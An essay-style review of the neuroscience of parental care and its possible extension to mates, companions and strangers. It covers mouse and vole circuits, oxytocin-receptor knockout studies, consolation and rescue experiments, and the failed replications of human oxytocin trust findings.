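According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), ordinary male mice stop attacking pups and become protective three weeks after mating, when their own young might be born. They turn infanticidal again about three weeks after the birth, when pups are usually weaned. In 1990 Glenn Perrigo and colleagues kept males on artificial days of 22 or 27 hours and found that the timing of the change depended on how many of these days had passed, not how many hours. Male mice seem to use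 time since mating as a stand-in for relatedness. The cue is crude, since it also leads them to protect other males' pups, but it works even if they can't recognise their own.

Care and attack depend on groups of neurons that oppose each other. In both sexes, certain neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure next to the MPOA, promote attacks on infants. These neurons and the MPOA neurons that promote care inhibit each other, so the more active group tends to shut the other down. Reproductive state shifts the balance between them. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) identified another group that opposes care. Mice investigated pups less, avoided them or behaved aggressively towards them, depending on which of these neurons' targets the experimenters stimulated.

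Some neurons can promote either care for pups or attacks on them. In male mice, weak stimulation of one population in the medial amygdala led to grooming of pups, while stronger stimulation could lead to killing. Logeman and colleagues found that androgens, such as testosterone, shift the balance toward aggression by acting on preoptic neurons involved in parenting.

When mice become carers, they lose a hostility or aversion to pups as well as gaining a motive to care for them. Sensitisation weakens pathways that make pups unpleasant to inexperienced animals and strengthens the response of reward pathways. In the extension account, care tends to evolve by the addition of a motive, but explaining how concern spread to companions and strangers may also require explaining what reduced fear and aggression towards them, as well as what made them attractive.

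### Hunger against care

In *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors*, Alcantara, Li and colleagues (2024) recreated in the laboratory a hungry mother's choice between eating and tending her pups. They released female mice into the middle of three chambers, with food and water on one side and a shelter, nesting material and scattered pups on the other. Some of the mice were nursing mothers, and others were virgins that had spent two or three days with pups and already cared for them.

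Well-fed mothers and virgin mice both gathered the pups before eating. After 16 to 18 hours without food, most virgins ate first, while most mothers still retrieved the pups first. The hungry mothers brought back every pup, but they took longer because they kept stopping to eat. They also ate less than when no pups were present. Hungry virgins ate about the same amount with or without pups present and retrieved fewer pups.

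Nursing mothers have a lot of hunger to override. The team's mice ate about 11 kilocalories a day before pregnancy and 42 while nursing, and mothers with bigger litters ate more. AgRP neurons, at the base of the hypothalamus, partly explain this increase. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and stimulating them makes even a full mouse eat. They were more active in nursing mothers than in virgins, even when both had plenty of food.

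AgRP neurons send fibres to the MPOA. Stimulating those fibres made well-fed mice eat more, retrieve fewer pups and build poorer nests. In another experiment, the team labelled the MPOA neurons that were active while mothers looked after pups, and later silenced those neurons. Hungry mothers then went to the food first. After ten minutes they had eaten more than usual, but the difference disappeared later in the session. Silencing the neurons changed the mothers' priorities without making them hungrier overall, as we would expect if care and hunger are separate drives.

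One group of MPOA neurons, those with a receptor called BRS3, did not fit this pattern. They make up about 6% of the region's neurons. When the team silenced them, virgin females retrieved fewer pups and built worse nests. The females also ate more, even in their home cages with no pups around. The team then activated the same kind of neuron in ten virgin males. Beforehand, five had attacked pups and one had retrieved them. With the neurons active, none attacked pups and five retrieved them.

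The BRS3 neurons come close to showing the stronger form of reuse, in which self-care and parental care still share neurons. But they promote fullness along with care, not hunger, so they are not evidence that a mother's hunger has extended to her pups' needs. Alcantara and colleagues suggest that the overlap helps keep a mother in the nest by reducing her urge to forage. However, the cells that restrain eating may not be the ones that promote care, since neurons that share one receptor may still do different jobs, and individual BRS3 neurons varied in how they responded to pups.

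Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, found that hunger can make virgin female mice attack pups. The females had never met pups, and such mice rarely attack them when well fed. After a few hours without food, around 60% attacked, and feeding them reduced the attacks. Food deprivation did not make them more likely to attack adult intruders or prey. They also did not seem to regard the pups as food. AgRP activity drops when a hungry mouse detects something to eat, but it rose when these mice investigated a pup.

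The attackers were no hungrier than the others, judging by how much they ate and their levels of the hunger hormone ghrelin. Aggression varied with the reproductive cycle, from 32% of mice at one stage to 70% at another, depending on the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol. When the team removed oestrogen receptors from the MPOA, every mouse attacked after going without food, compared with an expected 40%. Removing progesterone receptors instead reduced the share that attacked to 23%, from an expected 53%. Neither change made well-fed mice attack.

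Alcantara and colleagues starved their virgins for much longer but reported no such attacks, most likely because the virgins had already lived with pups. Jamieson and Kohl note that hunger does not make sensitised females attack pups, so a few days' experience with pups may be enough to prevent the attacks.

Cao's team also changed how mice treated pups without changing how much they ate. AgRP neurons release a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y. Reducing neuropeptide Y in the fibres to the MPOA delayed attacks by hungry mice but did not affect their appetite. Blocking the ion channels through which it acts made well-fed mice attack, again without affecting how much they ate, although this experiment had only four treated mice and five controls. Hunger and parental care evidently affect each other, but experimenters can manipulate care separately, which strongly supports the rival-drive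 reading.

### Whether a pup's distress is painful to its mother

Homeostatic coupling requires more than shared neurons: a pup's need has to distress the mother herself, as it does Churchland's imagined rat.

The best evidence for this comes from the lateral habenula, a small brain structure that responds to unpleasant events. In female mice, pup distress calls activate habenula neurons associated with negative feeling, which are also active while a mouse retrieves a pup. Damaging the habenula of first-time mothers, or silencing it for long periods, disrupts retrieval and nest building. A natural interpretation is that the mother finds the calls unpleasant and fetches the pup to stop them.

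But virgin females also find the calls unpleasant, and many of them ignore pups, so something else must turn the discomfort into help. Sensitisation also weakens the pathway that carries this aversive signal to the habenula, even as the mice become better carers. This suggests that discomfort at the calls is not the main reason mice help pups, although an experienced carer may need less prompting. Mothers still care well for their pups after losing any single sense, so distress at the sound of calls cannot be essential to their care.

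Stress tends to reduce parental care, so a pup's distress cannot prompt care by activating the mother's stress system as a whole. When experimenters infused corticotropin-releasing hormone, which sets off the body's stress response, into the brains of virgin rats, the rats retrieved and groomed pups less, and at high doses they killed them. The urocortin neurons Autry studied, which promote neglect and aggression, also receive input from stress neurons. Motherhood partly protects against the effects of stress, since mouse mothers largely keep up their care when stressed.

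The brain's own opioids relieve an animal's pain, so they may also relieve pain it feels on behalf of its young. In rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour, and drugs that block opioid receptors lengthen bouts of nursing. Both findings fit coupling. Morphine would relieve the distress that moves the mother to act, and a mother whose opioids are blocked would get less relief from nursing and so continue for longer. But morphine also sedates, and opioids may inhibit the parenting circuit directly. Direct inhibition would better explain why one type of opioid receptor becomes scarcer in the hypothalamus after birth, when a mother has to start caring for her young.

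A litter's needs do affect the mother's homeostasis in one straightforward way, through her milk. Producing it takes energy, and she eats nearly four times as much as before. But she would need that food even if she didn't care about the pups. The mice without prolactin receptors in the MPOA made milk but neglected their young, which shows that this bodily link can exist without the motive to care for them.

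A more direct kind of coupling might involve temperature. The BRS3 neurons help to raise a mouse's body temperature in the cold, and pups call more when they are cold. Alcantara and colleagues therefore suggest that these neurons could signal cold in both the mouse herself and her pups. If so, Churchland's description of the rat mother would be close to literally true. But the team recorded the neurons' responses to pups and food, not to chilled pups or the mouse's own cooling. Testing the idea would require varying the two temperatures separately. If the neurons also signal the pups' cold, the same neurons should respond when the pups cool and the mother stays warm, and she should work harder to reach them.

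### What kind of extension this is

Competition between hunger and care does not by itself rule out coupling. Suppose a mother has a single drive that adds her pups' shortfalls, multiplied by a coupling weight, to her own. She would still leave the nest once she was hungry enough. But AgRP neurons dampen the parenting circuit itself, which is evidence against this simple model. Hunger increases a mother mouse's own need and also makes her respond less to her pups' needs. The coupling weight would have to fall as she got hungrier, and also change with her hormones and her experience of pups.

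Even a variable weight doesn't easily explain the attacks, because a weight of zero would give a mouse no reason to harm a pup unless the attack met some need of her own. Cao's hungry females do not seem to have attacked for food. Their behaviour makes more sense if care has dedicated neurons and other neurons actively oppose it.

For mice, the rival-drive reading has the most support. The reuse reading is also true, trivially for dopamine and more interestingly for the BRS3 neurons, but an overlap in living mice cannot show which function came first. Comparing species could help answer that, and work on poison frogs and cichlid fish has begun to reveal principles of parental control that mammals share. Coupling remains possible, and the habenula results are the best reason to take it seriously, but nobody has yet shown that a mother's distress tracks her pups' condition as coupling requires.

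This is a problem for Churchland's image of an enlarged "me", though not necessarily for her claim that mothers care. A drive aimed at the pups' welfare would be other-regarding concern, and arguably a clearer case of it than a wish to end one's own discomfort. It is uncertain whether the drive is aimed at their welfare or only at having pups close by. Pressing a lever for pups fits either possibility. Nest building is slightly better evidence that the drive is aimed at welfare. Alcantara's mice built little or no nest when there were no pups, so they were not building to keep themselves warm. A stronger test would be to warm and feed scattered pups where they lay and see whether the mother still carried them back to the nest.

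## How care reaches mates, companions and strangers

If wider concern grew out of parental care, the brain systems that make a mother look after her pups should also operate when animals bond with a mate, comfort a companion or help a stranger. Churchland wrote in 2015 that it was not entirely clear whether evolution had reused them in this way.

Researchers know most about pair bonds, which are lasting preferences for a particular mate. In 2016 the neuroscientists Michael Numan and Larry Young argued that pair bonds evolved from the bond between mother and infant, because both seem to depend on oxytocin and dopamine acting together in the brain's reward regions. But Young had earlier suggested that a male's bond with his mate evolved partly from territorial defence, which involves vasopressin in many vertebrates. If so, care for offspring might explain the origin of pair bonds in females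 but only part of it in males.

### Prairie voles and montane voles

Biologists trapping wild voles tended to catch prairie voles in pairs, often the same pair repeatedly. Montane voles, a related species, usually turned up alone. *But What Behavior?* recounts how this led researchers to develop a laboratory test of partner preference. The experimenter tethers a vole's partner at one end of an enclosure and an unfamiliar animal at the other, then lets the vole move freely between them. Bonded prairie voles mostly huddle with their partners and often attack the stranger.

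The two species differ in where their receptors are. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region that receives dopamine from the ventral tegmental area. In montane voles, according to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, the receptors are concentrated in regions that control sexual behaviour. Prairie voles also have more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. The usual explanation is that mating releases both peptides, which act on a prairie vole's reward regions while it is smelling its mate, so it learns to find that individual rewarding. A montane vole has few receptors in those regions.

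Experiments that changed the signals support this explanation. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes how females came to prefer a male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, unless they also received a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors. In males, blocking vasopressin receptors before mating could prevent them from preferring a partner and from attacking strangers. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, a promiscuous species, and the males began to prefer the females they had mated with.

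Churchland noted in her 2015 paper that mice do not show the vasopressin pattern found in voles. The vole pattern is therefore one way to build a bond, and other mammals may have different ones.

Experiments on the accumbens come closer than any of this evidence to connecting bonding with parental care. Young female prairie voles that received extra oxytocin receptors there grew up to be more affectionate towards their partners and took better care of unfamiliar pups. In 2015 Alaine Keebaugh and colleagues did the reverse, using RNA interference to reduce the number of receptors from a young age. Those females cared for pups less and were worse at forming a partner preference.

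One mechanism therefore affects both behaviours, but as with dopamine, it may not be specific to care. The shared step could be learning that a particular animal is worth approaching. Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, also found that males varied a lot in partner preference and in paternal care, but that the two did not correlate. If one system set the strength of both, males with a stronger partner preference should usually provide more paternal care. Noise in brief laboratory tests can hide a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

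### Voles born without oxytocin receptors

Most of this evidence came from experiments that used drugs and viruses. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead used gene editing to breed "knockout" voles that never had a working oxytocin receptor. They made three lines, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that a radioactive tracer that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in these voles.

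Each knockout vole lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex and then took a partner preference test. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. Every group except the males of one line also attacked strangers significantly more than partners.

The knockout voles were attentive parents too. They spent most of their time in the nest with their pups, and the team never found pups scattered around the cage. Mothers even nursed some of their young, which mice without the receptor cannot do. But fewer litters survived to weaning, a difference that was significant in one of the two lines the team followed, and the surviving pups were lighter. Poor milk release is the most likely cause, but the mothers may also have nursed in a subtly different way.

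On its face, this counts against Churchland's view that the oxytocin-vasopressin network is what allowed care to spread. In The Scientist's article *Monogamous Rodents Don't Need "Love Molecule" To Pair Up*, Alexander Ophir, a vole researcher at Cornell University, said the field would have to reimagine what oxytocin does.

Her defenders have two good replies. A brain that develops without a receptor may compensate for its absence, while a drug given to an adult leaves no time for that. Oxytocin might also act through vasopressin receptors, since the two peptides are similar enough to bind to each other's receptors. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of compensation and found no increase in either peptide and no change in vasopressin receptors, although they checked the receptors in only a few animals. These checks don't rule out the second reply, because oxytocin could work through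 the usual number of vasopressin receptors.

The earlier drugs may instead have misled researchers by also acting on other receptors. Keebaugh's team avoided that problem by using RNA interference, which targets the receptor's own messenger RNA, and still found weaker bonds. This makes compensation or redundancy more likely than twenty years of misleading drug results. Breeding voles that lack both receptors would test redundancy. To test compensation, researchers could turn the gene down in adults, and *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a tool that can do this without cutting the DNA.

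Later studies found effects that the first tests had missed. In those tests, the voles had already spent a week with a partner, which is long enough to hide a delay in bonding. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* reports that after less time together, knockout voles huddled with their partners less than normal voles did and showed a weaker preference for them. The journal's editors judged the evidence solid but wanted larger samples.

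Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that the effects of losing the receptor's function depend on sex. All the females, with or without the receptor, preferred their partners after only six hours together. The knockout females were less interested in males they had just met, and once bonded they tended to avoid strange males. Among males tested after five days, all ten normal voles preferred their partners, but only five of the nine knockouts clearly did, and three strongly preferred the stranger. Knockout males were also friendlier than normal males when they first met a female, and none of them struck her.

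The team recorded activity in the accumbens throughout. As the bond formed, activity during contact with the partner increased in knockout females, just as it did in normal females. So the change in the reward system that is thought to explain the bond can happen without the receptor thought to cause that change.

### Bonds between companions

Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex, which Annaliese Beery calls friendships. Her laboratory at Berkeley tested these friendships in the same knockout voles. Normal voles preferred a cagemate to a stranger after about 24 hours together. Knockouts showed no preference at that point and took up to a week to develop one, according to Robert Sanders's account of the study for the University of California.

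Even then the friendships were fragile. When Beery's team put established pairs into a set of connected rooms with other voles, normal animals stayed near their companions before mixing with the others, while knockouts mixed at once. In another test, voles could press a lever to reach either a familiar animal or a stranger. Normal females usually pressed more for the familiar one, whether a mate or a friend. Knockout females did so only for mates. They were also less aggressive towards strangers and less inclined to avoid them.

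The team used a new sensor to check whether the knockout voles made up for the missing receptor by releasing more oxytocin. The knockouts released less, and from fewer sites in the accumbens. But the measurements came from electrically stimulated brain tissue, so they may not reflect what happens when voles meet. Devanand Manoli, who bred the knockouts, said in The Transmitter's article *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that the remaining oxytocin could still act through vasopressin receptors.

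Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are sociable with more than how sociable they are. This fits poorly with the idea that oxytocin lets care spread outwards. If oxytocin attaches an animal to one companion and turns it against outsiders, it can extend care to a few individuals but also limits how far care spreads. Long's knockout females are an exception to this pattern, because they avoided strange males.

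The order in which the bonds evolved is also uncertain. In Churchland's sequence, care extends from offspring to mates, then to kin and allies. Beery suspects that in voles, companionship came before monogamy, because most of the species she has tested prefer familiar companions and only a couple of those are monogamous. Care for offspring could still have come before both, but then it would not have spread to companions through mates.

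Some companionship may involve little attraction. *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles* (Beery, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) compared prairie voles with meadow voles, which live in groups for part of the year. Meadow voles huddled with familiar animals but did not work very hard to reach them, which suggests that their groups depend more on tolerance than on reward. An animal can come to live peacefully with others by losing its hostility, without coming to want their company or care about their welfare.

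### Comforting a companion

Researchers have also studied how animals respond to another's distress, because huddling with an animal doesn't show concern for it. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues at Emory University separated pairs of prairie voles and gave one of each pair mild foot shocks out of the other's sight. When each pair was reunited, the unshocked vole licked and groomed its companion sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. Prairie voles did this for mates and other familiar animals but not for strangers, and meadow voles did not do it at all.

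*A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep* reports that the comforting voles also came to match their stressed companion's fear, anxiety and physiological state. Their stress hormones rose if they could not reach the companion to comfort it. Burkett's team found increased activity in the voles' anterior cingulate cortex, part of the region that MacLean linked to nursing and contact calls. Blocking oxytocin receptors there stopped the extra grooming.

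This is close to what homeostatic coupling predicts, since one vole's distress distresses the other. The evidence is arguably better for voles than for mothers and pups, where the extension account says coupling began. But two animals can be distressed together without the distress being why one helps the other. Even if it is, the helper may be trying to relieve its own distress.

Comforting another animal may also be rewarding. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on work by Geng and colleagues, describes a pathway in which vasopressin from the hypothalamus acts on the amygdala, which then engages the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward. The pathway makes an animal groom a familiar companion in pain and lick its injury. Afterwards, stress hormone levels fall in both animals. The helper could keep returning because comforting relieves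 its own stress or because it is rewarding, and an observer couldn't tell which from its behavior alone.

Serotonin is part of the mechanism too, along with oxytocin and vasopressin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*) silenced the fibres that bring serotonin to the anterior cingulate cortex in mandarin voles, another monogamous species. The voles then spent less time grooming a distressed partner.

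Mice comfort one another too, and sometimes comfort strangers. In *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors*, mice groomed others that had just had surgery. Those that knew the other mouse groomed it more and became more anxious afterwards. In *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) saw mice groom distressed strangers during an experiment on something else. The finding is therefore preliminary, but the team is also less likely to have set out to find it.

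### Rescue

Grooming takes an animal little effort. Rescue can take more, and experimenters can measure whether the other animal benefits. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* describes early experiments in which rats stopped pressing a bar for food while another rat was receiving shocks, and pressed a bar to release a rat that hung squealing from a hoist. A 1963 follow-up found that rats would also press a bar to turn off white noise, so the rats in the hoist experiment might have wanted only to stop the squealing.

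In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube whose door opened only from outside. Over 12 days of sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 controls whose tube was empty or held a toy. Critics replied that the rats may have wanted company, and the results of a later experiment by Alan Silberberg and colleagues largely fit that explanation.

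In Bartal's next study, in 2014, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a strain they had never lived with. After sharing a cage with one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats fostered from birth with another strain freed rats of that strain but not rats of their own biological strain. Help thus spread from known individuals to others that resembled them. We would expect this if care evolved to follow cues that usually indicated kinship, and the fostering result shows that rats can learn those cues from early companions.

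*Helping behavior in prairie voles* examined oxytocin's role in rescue. Nobuya Sato's laboratory in Japan used 80 normal voles and 16 knockouts, which lacked the oxytocin receptor. A vole could open a door to let a companion out of water. Normal voles got quicker at this over the sessions, but not when the companion was dry. Knockouts were worse at learning to open the door and took less interest in the soaked companion. Voles without the receptor can form pair bonds yet are less helpful, though the sample of 16 was small and the knockouts may have been slow to learn rather than indifferent.

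Mice also respond to unconscious companions. In 2025 Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California put mice with an anaesthetised partner. The mice spent nearly half of a 13-minute test attending to it, first sniffing and grooming, then biting its mouth and pulling its tongue. Pulling the tongue opened the airway, and partners treated this way recovered sooner. When the researchers placed a small object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion removed the object in about 80% of cases. Biting and tongue-pulling were more common between familiar mice and stopped once the partner began to move. They also required oxytocin signalling.

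A mouse can behave this way without understanding unconsciousness, and the behaviour doesn't look much like pup care, apart from the grooming. In a companion study, Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that mice treated unresponsive partners differently from stressed ones, and that the medial amygdala represented the two differently. Rescue and comforting may therefore be partly separate responses, and if so, parental care could be the source of only one.

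### Whether pup care and comforting share a circuit

Parental care depends on the medial preoptic area (MPOA), so that is the obvious place to look for a circuit shared with care for other adults. In 2021 Hong's group found neurons in the medial amygdala that make mice groom distressed companions, and traced the effect to the fibres these neurons send to the MPOA. A region needed for licking pups is thus also involved in comforting adults.

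A more specific overlap involves the MPOA neurons that carry the calcitonin receptor. Jamieson and Kohl report that these neurons are active when mothers and other carers are with pups, that stimulating them promotes care and reduces attacks, and that silencing them disrupts maternal behaviour. In 2022 Kansai Fukumitsu, Kumi Kuroda and colleagues found that the same receptor makes adult female mice seek one another's company. Isolated females at first tried hard to reach other mice, but tried less when the team reduced the receptor or amylin, the molecule that activates it. Kuroda's team took this as support for the idea that companionship in mammals evolved from maternal care.

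This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap in the accumbens, because these neurons are part of the parental circuit and do more than help mice learn about rewards. But wanting company is different from wanting to help, and as with the BRS3 neurons, cells that share a receptor may have different functions. One group of galanin neurons even seems to make mice less interested in other adults.

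A direct test would be to label the MPOA neurons that are active while a mouse looks after pups, then silence them when a cagemate is in distress. If both pup care and comforting declined, the case for a common circuit would be strong. The experimenters would have to check that the mouse had not simply lost interest in touching other mice.

### Preston's offspring-care model

Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has a detailed theory of how care for infants could lead people to help strangers, which she set out in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013) and a book, *The Altruistic Urge* (2022). Preston argues that rushing to rescue a stranger evolved from the kind of retrieval seen when a rat carries a stray pup back to the nest, and that it uses brain systems both species inherited from a common ancestor. Retrieval is a good starting point because rats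 are so undiscriminating about which pups they retrieve. In an experiment published in 1969, mother rats could press a bar to have a pup delivered, and some fetched hundreds of pups in a row.

On this theory, people should feel the strongest urge to help when a situation resembles that of an infant in trouble: the victim is helpless and distressed, the need is immediate, and the observer knows what to do. Most of these conditions held in January 2007, when a man having a seizure fell onto the tracks of the New York subway as a train approached. Wesley Autrey, a construction worker who did not know him, jumped down and held him flat between the rails while the train passed over them both. Autrey had left his two young daughters on the platform. Hamilton's rule would never favour that choice by itself, but the choice makes sense as the effect of an old response to helplessness.

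Preston also thinks people often fail to help because they are frightened or unsure what to do, and so are torn, like virgin rats that are not yet used to pups. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since it can explain both helping and standing by. To test it fairly, researchers would have to rate the victim's helplessness and the observer's competence beforehand, and then predict who will help.

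*Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* (Marsh, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) likewise traces human helping to hormonal systems that first served reproduction and parental care. It states this as background to a review of oxytocin and does not test it.

Preston's theory would lose much of its support, at least in mice, if silencing the neurons for pup care left comforting and rescue intact. That result would not completely refute the theory, because circuits with a common origin can separate, as the bones of the ear did from the jaw.

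Mother rats retrieve almost any pup, but Burkett's voles comforted only animals they knew, and Bartal's rats freed only familiar kinds of rat. If help for adults came from the mothers' undiscriminating response, its selectivity needs explaining. Preston can answer that a strange adult may be dangerous in a way that a pup is not, so fear suppresses the urge to help. Loren Martin, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues found some support for this in 2015. When they gave mice a drug that stops the body making stress hormones, the mice reacted to a stranger's pain as they normally would to a cagemate's. However, the mice shared the stranger's pain, which is not the same as helping.

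Some animals whose brains have nothing like a mammal's parental circuit also rescue each other. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues reported in 2009 that ants of one Mediterranean species dig out a snared nestmate and bite at the thread holding it. They do not help ants from other colonies this way. Ant workers rear young, so care and rescue may still be linked, but rescue clearly evolved more than once and does not require the mechanism Preston describes.

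Preston's theory would be harder to defend if people were as eager to help a capable ally as a helpless stranger when the need and the sacrifice were the same. Reciprocity or mutual dependence would explain that better, since both favour helping people who can be useful later. People also often help with no helpless victim in view, as when they give a tenth of their salary to a charity every month or spend years campaigning for prison reform. Preston's theory might explain what first moved them, but it is much less able to explain why they keep going.

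## Oxytocin and concern for others in humans

Churchland hypothesizes that oxytocin plays a large part in human bonding, but voles can form pairs without its receptor, which suggests that its part is smaller or easier to replace. The human evidence is weaker still. Researchers can't add receptors to a volunteer's brain or silence the neurons that make oxytocin, so they use indirect methods. Much of what they reported in the first decade of this research has not held up.

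### How researchers study oxytocin in people

The simplest method is to measure oxytocin in blood, saliva or urine and see whether people with more of it behave differently. This can't show cause and effect, and the level in the blood may be a poor guide to the level in the brain, because very little oxytocin crosses between them. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, found four studies that had measured it in both blood plasma and the fluid around the brain. Only one found a significant positive correlation.

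Even the blood level is hard to measure. Laboratories use antibodies that bind to oxytocin, but many of these also bind to other substances in plasma unless the laboratory first removes those substances, a step called extraction. In a 2013 paper, Michael McCullough, Churchland and Armando Mendez questioned whether the data on oxytocin and human behaviour could be trusted, because many researchers had skipped this step. Skipping it can make the estimate 10 to 1,000 times too high, and the inflated figures may not even correlate with the true ones.

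In *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust* (2014), Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues checked whether extraction affects oxytocin measurements by adding a known amount of oxytocin to plasma. The two common types of test detected the added oxytocin only after extraction. The team then took repeated blood samples from 82 people playing a game that depended on trust, and found no significant relationship between oxytocin and trust. An earlier study of 1,158 people had found more trust at very high and very low levels of oxytocin than in between, but it used unextracted samples.

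Other researchers compare people with different variants of the oxytocin receptor gene. Behaviour can't alter the variants a person inherits, so it can't be the cause of any link between them. But with many variants and many behaviours to compare, some will match by chance. Nave and colleagues report that large samples showed no consistent link between particular variants and trust.

Brain imaging shows where activity changes when someone looks at a baby or a person in pain, but not whether that activity is necessary for the response or whether oxytocin is involved. When Marsh and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, no tracer could map oxytocin receptors in a living human brain.

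Only nasal sprays allow a true experiment. Researchers randomly give volunteers oxytocin or a placebo, usually wait about 45 minutes, and then test them. It is unclear how much of the oxytocin reaches the brain. Nave and colleagues knew of one study that had found raised oxytocin in the fluid around the human brain after a spray. It had treated three people, and their levels rose only after 75 minutes, when most experiments would be nearly over. Marsh and colleagues cite better evidence from macaques, in which labelled oxytocin given through the nose reached brain regions along the nerves that run from the nose and face.

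### The trust experiments

The experiment that made oxytocin famous, reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005), used an oxytocin spray and a game played for real money. Two anonymous players each received 12 units. One, the investor, could send some or all of his units to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The trustee could then return as much or as little as he liked, so an investor who sent all 12 units might end up much richer or with nothing.

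Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum on average, compared with 6 of the 29 given a placebo. The average transfer was 9.6 units with oxytocin and 8.1 with the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random mechanism replaced the trustee, which suggested that it affected trust rather than a general willingness to gamble. The difference in the trust game was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.029), which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

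Trust is also an odd measure of concern for others, because an investor may send money in the hope of getting more back. The trustee's choice is closer to concern, since he gains nothing by returning money to a stranger he won't play with again, and trustees given oxytocin returned no more than the others. Taken at face value, the most famous result in the field showed that oxytocin made people more willing to entrust money to a stranger but not more generous to him. That fits Churchland's claim that oxytocin dampens fear better than it fits the idea that oxytocin extends care to strangers.

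The press nevertheless used names such as "love hormone" for oxytocin, and online shops sold sprays that supposedly increased trust. Churchland rejects the label "love molecule", and a 2012 review she wrote with Piotr Winkielman questioned how oxytocin works and what the experiments meant. Her hypothesis requires oxytocin to be one part of a system for attachment, which could be true even if a nasal dose has very little effect.

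By 2015 Nave and colleagues could find six attempts to replicate the trust result, at least in outline. In the closest, by some of the original team, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 of a unit before the investors received any feedback. Pooling the original experiment and these six, with 481 people in total, gave a Cohen's d of 0.077 (95% confidence interval −0.124 to 0.278). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Detecting an effect even at the top of the confidence interval would take more than 400 people, far more than any of the experiments had used.

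A second trust result seemed much stronger. A Belgian team had volunteers answer intimate questions about their sexual habits and put the answers in an envelope. Of those given a placebo, 80% sealed and taped the envelope, compared with 7% of those given oxytocin. But the experimenters knew who had received which spray. The same laboratory repeated the test twice with the experimenters also unaware of this, and Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) reported in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* that the effect disappeared both times.

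That failure led the laboratory to publish all its results. *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?* (Lane, Luminet and colleagues, 2016) described eight studies with 453 people and 25 tasks. Oxytocin had a significant overall effect on only one task, the envelope task. The pooled effect on the psychological measures was d = 0.003, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10. Yet only one of the five articles the laboratory had published from these studies reported a null result, because journals kept rejecting the other null results.

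Some of those tasks measured concern directly. In one study of 60 men, those given oxytocin reported somewhat less compassion for a story character who suffered a misfortune (d = −0.39), and less sympathy in a separate task (d = −0.42). Neither difference was significant, but the results don't support the idea that oxytocin increases caring and a trust task failed to detect it.

A null result may mean only that the study was too small to detect an effect. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* examined 34 such results from one laboratory's unpublished data and found that 73.5% were too imprecise to distinguish a negligible effect from a worthwhile one. Lane and colleagues cite an estimate that the average intranasal oxytocin study of healthy people had a 16% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. When studies are that weak and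 journals prefer positive results, many published effects will be flukes, and the real ones will look larger than they are.

In response, Ernst Fehr, the senior member of the 2005 team, helped run a larger trial with its analysis fixed in advance. Declerck, Boone and colleagues tested 677 men in Germany and Belgium and published the results in 2020 as *Oxytocin and Trust*. Critics of the failed replications had pointed out that the original volunteers sat together before playing, so some of the new volunteers did the same, while others never met. The team expected oxytocin to have its strongest effect among those who had met, but found no effect in that group. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* quotes the paper as concluding that the general hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed".

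One possible exception, which the team had not predicted, appeared among men who scored low on a trust questionnaire and had not met the other players. Fehr and others therefore recruited 359 low-trusting men for a new preregistered trial, published in August 2026. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues found that those given oxytocin sent about 15% more. Adding 219 men from an earlier sample raised the figure to 16.9%, but that sample had suggested the hypothesis, so it can't count as an independent test.

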